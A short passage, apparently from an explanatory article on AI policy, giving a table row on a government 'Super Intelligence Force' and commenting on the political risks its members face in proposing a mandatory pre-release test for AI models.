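| Super Intelligence Force | Through a planned reporting system | It has announced no such power | Nobody so far | Doubtful |

The force's report is due in February. Its members could easily recommend further study, whatever they believed. They would take a risk by proposing a fixed test that any company's model must pass before release, because the first model to fail might belong to a company the president likes.
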